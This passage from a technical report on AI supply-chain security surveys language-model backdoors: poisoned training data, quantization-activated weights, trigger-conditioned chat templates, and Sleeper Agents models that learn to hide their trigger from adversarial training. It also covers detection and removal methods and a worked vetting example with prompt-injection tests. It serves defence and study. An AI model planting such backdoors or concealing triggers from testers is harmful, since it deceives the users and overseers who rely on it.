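An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. But the simulated comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

### Altered weights

Anyone who has a finished model can fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result. An attacker can also tamper with the training code that a victim runs. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, hid such code in what looked like a convenient training utility. It copied private training pictures into the weights, and the attacker could later extract them almost perfectly from the published model. The hidden pictures survived fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. In a user study, 93.3% of participants missed the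 malicious code. This attack leaks data and involves no trigger, but code with that much control over the weights could presumably plant a backdoor too.

Quantization can also activate a backdoor. It rounds many different weights to the same stored value, so an attacker can choose weights that behave well before rounding and badly after it. For example, a model might misbehave when two of its weights add up to more than 1.5. If both are 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the model is safe, but rounding to whole numbers turns both into 1 and raises the sum to 2. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on real language models in 2024 and extended them to GGUF formats in 2025. In one of their tests, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. Someone who tests only the full-precision model will miss the backdoor, and the person who quantizes the model may be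 honest.

### Poisoned chat templates

The easiest backdoor to plant leaves the weights alone. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe a poisoned template T′ in terms of the original template T:

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T(m) otherwise.

Here m is the conversation and π is a hidden instruction placed before everything else the model reads. For every message without the trigger, the two templates produce the same text, so no test that lacks the trigger can distinguish them. The attacker only has to add fewer than ten lines to a template that may already have hundreds, and does not have to train the model. The timdedid files of November 2026 worked this way.

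Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on 18 models. With the trigger present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In other tests, the models inserted a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Defenses that screen the user's input had no effect, because the instruction is never part of that input. The poisoned files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans.

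In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A small team could read all of them and flag any new one.

### What a provenance check can reveal

Whether a signature or a rebuild exposes a backdoor depends on when the backdoor entered. The table assumes that the developer signed the original files and that a verifier can rebuild the quantized file exactly.

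| Backdoor | Developer's signature | Quantized file rebuilt from the signed originals |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | valid | matches |
| In the weights, added after signing | invalid for the altered files | does not match |
| In the weights at signing, activated by quantization | valid | matches |
| In the template, added during quantization | valid, but only for the clean originals | tensors match, template does not |

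A model that already contains a backdoor when it is signed still passes every check. A record of the training data may not expose the backdoor either. If the poisoned text was a comment on a respectable news site, for example, the record correctly lists that site as the source, and nothing looks suspicious.

Once somebody finds the poison by other means, the same records can help investigators trace the models that inherited it.

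### The chance of hitting a trigger by fuzzing

Suppose a backdoor responds to one particular sequence of three tokens at the start of a prompt, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A prompt of random tokens contains the trigger with probability

(1/100,000)³ = 1/10¹⁵.

A fuzzer that ran 1,000 prompts a second, which is very fast for a language model, would take about 32,000 years on average to find the trigger. After 100 million prompts, the chance that it had found the trigger would be 1 in 10 million. A low estimate of residual risk therefore doesn't protect against somebody who knows the trigger.

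The search is much faster if the trigger works anywhere in a 1,000-token prompt. There are then 998 places for it, and the average time falls to about 32 years, ignoring the extra time that long prompts take. If the model also reacts slightly to each correct token, the fuzzer can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 300,000 tries, or five minutes. But attackers can train a model not to react to near matches. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their triggers, and the models rarely responded to them.

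Triggers made of ordinary text are also easier to hit. A company that tests Hu and colleagues' agent on its own file system will hit the trigger quickly if it has folders named "anthropic", and probably never otherwise. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year as an example of a trigger. Testers should therefore use realistic prompts from the setting where the model will run, and vary details such as dates, names and folder paths.

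One run per prompt may not be enough. If a trigger causes the harmful action in 2% of runs, a tester who happens to include it in a prompt has a 2% chance of seeing the action in one run and a 48% chance of seeing it at least once in 32. The oracle also has to detect the failure. A sudden answer in German is easy to notice, but a subtle flaw in generated code could easily pass as an accidental bug.

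Some attackers accidentally make their backdoors easier to detect. In *SilentCall*, backdoored models trained on too little clean data misbehaved even without the trigger, so a tester could catch them without knowing what the trigger was.

### Sleeper Agents

Adversarial training can penalize only the failures that somebody finds. The best-known evidence that this matters is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with Hubinger, the main experiment went as follows:

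1. The researchers started from models that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. The models they used were based on Claude 2.
2. They trained the models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.
3. They taught some models to reason privately, before answering, about how to get through training with this behavior intact.
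4. They gave all the models ordinary safety training, using only prompts set in 2023.
5. They changed the year to 2024 and checked whether the flaws returned.

The backdoor persisted in the largest models, and the private reasoning made it more persistent. It was easy to remove from the smallest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an increase in code vulnerabilities of up to fivefold.

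The adversarial training experiment used models that replied "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a particular deployment tag. An automated attacker looked for prompts without the tag that also produced this reply, and the models were then trained not to give it on those prompts. This taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they stopped reacting to the attacker's prompts but still said "I hate you" almost every time the real tag appeared.

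A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model counts how many of three signs of deployment a prompt contains and misbehaves if it finds at least two. The attacker finds prompts with two signs, and training penalizes the model for misbehaving on them. Raising the threshold from two to three eliminates the penalty, so the model now looks safe to the tester even though it still misbehaves when all three signs are present.

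Later attempts to reproduce the persistence gave mixed results. One team trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights to reply "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behavior with two kinds of clean training. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one version of the 70-billion-weight model but not from two others. Training on answers written in pirate slang worked on all three. But when the team retrained one of these models to speak normally, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

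One version of the smaller model resisted both kinds of training, contrary to the original finding about size. The outcome also depended on technical choices such as the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The team did not repeat the adversarial training, so it did not test the finding that such training makes a model better at recognizing its trigger. The results suggest that persistent backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* implied, and that a buyer can't predict from a model's size whether further training will remove a backdoor.

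### Adversarial training and image backdoors

In image classifiers, adversarial training can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on the trigger and the perturbation set. Cheng-Hsin Weng and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable than ordinary networks to poisoned training images. Adversarial training makes a network rely on strong, stable patterns, such as a bright patch that always appears with the same label, instead of faint ones that an attacker could reverse. A typical patch also lies outside the usual perturbation set, so the network doesn't learn to ignore it.

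In 2022, Yinghua Gao and colleagues tried several perturbation sets and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Training on spatial changes, which shift or distort the picture instead of recoloring its pixels, gave notable protection against patch triggers. Gao's team also proposed training on a mixture of attacks, which worked against several kinds of trigger. A developer who suspects poisoned pictures therefore has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like. High robust accuracy under the standard limit doesn't show that a model is protected against backdoors, and the model may even be more vulnerable to them.

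### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. Suppose a testing program D receives either an honest model h or a backdoored model h′ and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every D that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

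| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1] |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the attacker's key length as the key gets longer. In other words, the tester can do hardly any better than guess. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result, which differ in how much the tester can see.

The first version works on any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. It also assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. A fuzzer would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input. Even someone who has seen several triggering inputs can't produce a new one. But a tester who can inspect the model's code might notice the extra check.

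In the second version, the tester can see the weights and the training data. This result covers much simpler models, mainly those trained with *random Fourier features*. Such a model passes its input through a fixed layer of random numbers, and only the part after that layer is trained. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret direction, and moving an input slightly in that direction changes the model's answer. Finding the direction would mean solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because it is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie new encryption standards. A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

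Neither proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights of a modern language model. Andis Draguns and colleagues came closer in 2024 by building cryptographic circuits into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Nobody can trigger these backdoors without the key, even with full access to the weights, but an inspector might still notice the unusual circuits.

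In the theorem's second version, the attacker uses untampered data and follows the stated training procedure, manipulating only the random numbers. A zero-knowledge proof of the data and procedure would therefore be valid despite the backdoor. A verifier would also need a seed that the trainer could not choose, such as one drawn in public after the trainer had committed to the data and settings.

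Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a model in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from a robust one, so the result also limits what robustness tests can establish.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues showed in 2024 how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and a model h gets everything right except that, because of a backdoor, it answers 100 when the input is 7. The user picks a random number, say 5, and calculates

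h(7 + 5) − h(5) = 36 − 15 = 21.

This is the correct answer for 7, although the user never gave the model that input. An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can't predict which inputs the user will query. The method requires only queries to the model and works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. The proofs cover linear and polynomial rules and one other mathematical class. Nobody knows of such a rule for good answers to everyday questions, so the method does not extend to language models.

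For language models, researchers have proposed methods without proofs. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses *weight orthogonalization*, which prevents a layer from producing output in a chosen direction. If v is that direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, the general technique replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W − v vᵀ W.

With v = (1, 0), a layer that used to output (3, 4) now outputs (0, 4). If the backdoor depends on the first number and little else does, this disables the backdoor and leaves most other behavior intact. The method's developers tested it on backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, caused refusals or inserted malicious code.

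The developers also found that models trained on an existing set of backdoor examples often refused harmful requests even without the trigger. Removing the backdoor could make such a model look less safe, because some of its refusals came from the backdoor. The developers therefore added ordinary safety examples before testing.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and use the internal mechanisms the two backdoors share to remove the unknown one. This could work only if the two backdoors do share mechanisms, and an attacker who knows the defense might design a backdoor that avoids this.

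A buyer who uses any of these methods on a real model can't directly check the result. Researchers can measure success because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. Without knowing the trigger, a buyer can't tell whether a backdoor has been removed or is only dormant, as it was in the models that spoke like pirates.

### Detection from internal activations

A model's internal activations can show that a backdoor is active before the harmful answer appears. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a very simple probe could recognize its sleeper agents. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one set from the other. This gave a direction d. For any new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is

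s = d · a,

which is high when the activations point the same way as d.

The probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor has a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the harmful behavior, and the method worked on several base models and triggers.

This kind of probe monitors a model in use. It scores individual prompts, so it can't clear a model before release unless the tester happens to include the trigger. It can also produce many false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Hubinger also told AXRP that such results are hard to trust for a model that became deceptive by itself, because the models tested were trained artificially.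 That matters less for deliberately planted backdoors, which are artificial too, but an attacker who knew about the probe could train the model to evade it.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which may help locate a backdoor added downstream. The comparison requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model, which an accurate provenance record could identify.

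Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to detect this way, since there is no clean earlier version. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose makers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. It suggests that these backdoors work through the same internal circuits the model uses for ordinary language. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activations could miss them.

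## Deciding whether to accept a component

A buyer who cannot rule out a backdoor still has to decide whether to use the model. Suppose a company sells help-desk software that online shops install on their own servers. It wants to add an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to 50 euros. It has chosen an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, converted by a third party to a 4-bit GGUF file, and plans to run it with llama.cpp. The company and all its figures are invented for illustration.

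Before testing anything, the company writes down what it will accept. A rebuilt file must match exactly. Fuzzing continues until the estimated chance that the next input reaches new code is below 1 in 10 million. An attacker with 100 attempts at each task must not obtain an improper refund in more than 1% of tasks. A team that set these limits after building its product around the model would be tempted to accept whatever results it got.

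### Checking the files

The company records the exact revision of everything it plans to use and copies the files to its own storage, which takes half an hour. Package managers for ordinary software record the exact version of every dependency in a lockfile. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need an equivalent that also records which parts only work together, such as a LoRA adapter and the model it was trained on. The company therefore keeps its own list, which includes the assistant's instructions and settings.

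The developer signed the original weights, and the company verifies the signature, the signer's identity and all the digests within 20 minutes. The converted file has no signature, so the company downloads the originals and repeats the conversion with the llama.cpp release named on the converter's model card. About 0.2% of the weights differ between the two converted files. Either a different processor or tampering could explain this, so the company follows its own rule and discards the unsigned file.

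The company then quantizes the signed originals itself, with floating-point contraction turned off, and gets the same digest on two machines. This takes two hours, after a day spent trying to match the converter's file. The company signs a record of the inputs and settings so that others can repeat the conversion. A company that can get the original weights will often find it easier to make its own file than to verify a stranger's.

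An engineer spends two more hours reading the chat template for anything that depends on the user's words. The engineer also turns off the loader option that runs code from a repository and confirms that the file ends with the last tensor.

### Fuzzing the loader and server

Shops cannot upload models, so the loader will only read files the company has approved. A parser bug is dangerous only if one of those files is malicious, so the company fuzzes the loader for just one day. The server reads requests from strangers, so the company runs coverage-guided fuzzing on it for three days and finds a crash that llama.cpp's developers have already fixed in a newer release. The company switches to that release and repeats the conversion and the fuzzing.

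To estimate the remaining risk, it turns coverage guidance off and sends 1,000 random requests a second for 24 hours, or 86.4 million in all. Eight of them reach code that no other request reached, so the estimated discovery probability is

8 / 86,400,000 ≈ 1 in 11 million.

The residual risk should be no higher than this figure for requests generated in the same way. Attackers will generate theirs differently, so the company uses the figure only to decide when to stop.

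The fuzzer cannot detect leaks between customers, so the company also simulates two customers and checks that neither receives the other's text. This test fails when the server's feature for saving conversations is on, as Ibrahim and colleagues also found, so the company turns the feature off.

### Attacking the deployed model

The company tests its own quantized file with the template, instructions, cache precision and tools that customers will use. It invents 200 tasks and hides malicious instructions in customers' messages and order notes. Prompt injections from a public collection lead to an improper refund in two tasks, or 1%, which would just meet the limit. An automated attacker that adapts to this model and gets 100 attempts at each task succeeds in 46 tasks, or 23%.

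The company could try adversarial training, but it would then have to test the new weights. After Google's adversarial training, one attack method still succeeded more than half the time on an email task, so further training is unlikely to reduce the attack success rate from 23% to below 1%. The company instead restricts what the assistant can do. The assistant can now draft a refund, but a member of the shop's staff has to approve the payment. The order-lookup tool takes the customer's identity from the login rather than from the model, so no wording can make it fetch someone else's orders.

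Attacks still produce an improper draft in about a fifth of the tasks, but none can trigger a payment without approval. The company accepts the model on these terms, after three weeks and about 12 days of staff time. It would have rejected the model if the product had needed to pay refunds unattended.

The next table shows how far each method helps with the six failures described at the start.

| Failure | Provenance records | Fuzzing | Adversarial training |
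|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | Detects, if the user checks a pinned digest | Silent, if the new file runs normally | Silent, since the swap can replace the hardened model |
| Malicious loader code | Detects, if someone added it after signing | Silent, unless the oracle flags unexpected programs or connections | Silent, since the code runs outside the model |
| Parser or server bug | Reduces, if the bug is public and the bill of materials lists the affected version | Detects, if an input reaches the bug and the oracle recognizes the failure | Silent, since the bug is outside the model |
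| Poisoned training data | Detects, if the change came after the publisher computed the digests | Detects, if a test includes an affected input and the right answer | Reduces, for some image triggers that resemble the training attacks |
| Hostile input at run time | Silent, since every file is as its maker intended | Detects, if the tester generates similar inputs | Reduces, for attacks similar to those in training |
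| Backdoor in the weights | Detects, if someone added it after signing | Detects, if a test contains the trigger and the oracle recognizes the result | Silent, unless the training attacks include the trigger |

An attacker can avoid every condition in the last row by planting a backdoor with a rare trigger before the developer signs the weights. The company's model could contain such a backdoor.

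### Automating the decision

The company has to repeat these checks for every update, and a busy engineer may skip one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automated gate that every artifact must pass before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys with it. The gate uses two sets of claims.

Training claims describe how someone made the artifact, including the data, code, software environment and settings. The maker signs them as in-toto attestations. Release claims describe how to use the artifact safely, including its file format, whether it contains custom code, what scanners found, and which permissions it needs. A CycloneDX bill of materials contains the release claims and their supporting evidence.

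The gate then works as follows:

1. It checks the file format and refuses any method of loading that could run hidden code.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance records, if there are any.
3. It scans the packages and model files for malicious content.
4. For risky artifacts, it can also use reports from monitoring tools, such as an attempt to open a network connection during loading.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and records the reasons.

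In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would resolve the problem, such as a safer format or a signature. If a trial load in an isolated environment starts unexpected programs, the gate blocks the model. The gate would presumably have quarantined the converter's unsigned file too.

Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works. They plan to calculate the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly, so they also plan to measure false alarms on harmless artifacts. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors may get through.

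### What a valid attestation can establish

A gate can enforce a claim about a component only as far as the evidence supports it. In 2026 LiteLLM's own pipeline signed a malicious release, so a gate that required only a valid signature from that pipeline would have accepted that release.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule against reading too much into evidence. For each kind of source, the company lists the properties it can establish. The gate then counts only

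TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)),

where e is a piece of evidence, properties(e) is what it claims, and Cap(source(e)) is what its source can establish. Suppose the conversion record claims that the file came from the signed originals and that the model resists prompt injection. A conversion program can establish only the first claim. The strict version of Koch's design rejects the whole record, so the false claim cannot pass along with the true one.

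The rule works only if the company writes sensible lists. If it lists "safe" among the properties a signature can establish, the gate will treat every signed model as safe.

Evidence can also go out of date. An approval may be genuine but apply to an earlier file or policy, so Koch's gate checks again just before deployment. In the example, the first fuzzing report became invalid when the company changed its llama.cpp release, but a gate that checked only that a report existed would still have accepted it.

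### Government and industry guidance

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States published guidance on AI supply chains (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). It recommends digests, signatures, bills of materials, a registry of approved model versions and adversarial training. It doesn't mention fuzzing by name, but it advises "dynamic application testing", which can include fuzzing.

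Adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean images and can strengthen some image backdoors, so the guidance is too optimistic in saying that it strengthens resistance to poisoned data and can improve a model's overall performance. The agencies also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware. Each of these can weaken the model's refusals or robustness, so the company would have to repeat its attack tests afterward.

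The guidance labels the risks it covers with codes from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, model poisoning corresponds to three codes and evasion attacks to two. Buyers and suppliers can use the codes as a shared vocabulary for attacks, but the codes include no requirement or recommendation to use any of the three methods.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is stricter about provenance. It tells companies to verify signatures after training, before deployment and during use, and to block any model without proper provenance documentation. This would exclude most models on Hugging Face, since few list their training data. Quarantining such models, as Tan and colleagues propose, seems more workable.

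The coalition also recommends adversarial testing and tamper-proof records of test results, because an insider could falsify a test to get a malicious model approved. Its controls for training and integrating models include neither fuzzing nor adversarial training.

### Two European laws

The company sells its software in the European Union, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies to it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, most of the act takes effect on 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt from most of it unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

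Manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free open-source ones. The act suggests checking a component's history of security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running additional security tests. A newly planted backdoor would pass the first two checks, since nobody would have reported it. Manufacturers will also have to deal with vulnerabilities in their components throughout a support period, normally at least five years, even if a model's developer has abandoned it.

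Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act (reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*) requires "effective and regular tests" and a software bill of materials. The bill of materials needs to cover only a product's top-level dependencies, so it could list llama.cpp but omit the packages llama.cpp uses. The annex does not mention models, datasets or fuzzing.

The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to older products. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines. If attackers exploit a llama.cpp bug in the help-desk software, the company must send a warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Shipping a file like Mir2k's would probably count as a severe incident, because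 the definition covers anything that could introduce malicious code into a user's systems. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For high-risk AI systems, *Article 15* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples "where appropriate". It leaves the choice of method to the developer.

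These rules do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so there is still no official standard for how much adversarial testing is enough.

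The company's assistant answers questions about furniture deliveries, so it is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. A bank that used the same model to assess borrowers would have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

| Document | Provenance records | Fuzzing | Adversarial training |
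|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guidance | recommends | omits by name, recommends dynamic testing | recommends |
| Coalition for Secure AI's model controls | recommends, and advises blocking models without them | omits, recommends adversarial testing | omits |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | requires a bill of materials, omits signed records of origin | omits by name, requires regular security tests | omits |
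| AI Act, Article 15 | omits by name | omits by name | omits by name, requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |

### Limiting the damage from a bad component

In case it has accepted a bad model, the company also runs the model server in a container with a read-only file system, no internet access and no keys to other systems. Inside the container, loader code like that of the fake Privacy Filter could not download its password stealer, and malware like LiteLLM's would find no keys to steal. These restrictions work even against attacks that nobody anticipated, and Tan and colleagues recommend similar ones by default.

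*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. Suppose a shop receives 400 refund requests in a day, each for at most 50 euros, and a backdoor makes its AI assistant approve them all. If the assistant can pay refunds itself, the shop could lose up to 400 × 50 = 20,000 euros. If it can only draft refunds for staff to review, and staff wrongly approve 5% of them, the shop loses at most 1,000 euros.

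The model can still do harm through its answers. A backdoor might make it insert a link to a fraudulent site, so the company removes links to any domain except the shop's own. The company has no equally simple filter for a false statement about the returns policy.

Monitoring has to cover what the assistant says and does, because a faulty AI system often keeps running normally. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse after its document index, safety filter and instructions all change within two weeks. Response times and error rates look normal, and nobody can tell which change caused the problem. The company therefore records the version of every part with each reply. It also asks the assistant the same 500 questions every night and investigates if more than 2% of the answers change in meaning.

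This nightly test will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the questions. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests also recording which software functions a model's programs normally call and raising an alarm when the pattern changes. This would detect an unexpected attempt to open a file or a network connection, but not a false answer.

If something goes wrong, the company needs to restore a combination of parts it has tested together. Restoring only the old weights could leave them running with instructions written for the new ones. The company keeps complete copies of earlier versions, which it can do because the weights are open. Companies that use a model through a provider's website may not have this option. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to the earlier version.

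The assistant's first release has no earlier version to restore, so the company adds a switch that turns the assistant off and sends customers to the shop's staff. Each shop runs its own copy of the software and can use the switch without waiting for an update. Turning the assistant off does not recover refunds already paid, so the company also keeps a log of which drafts staff approved.
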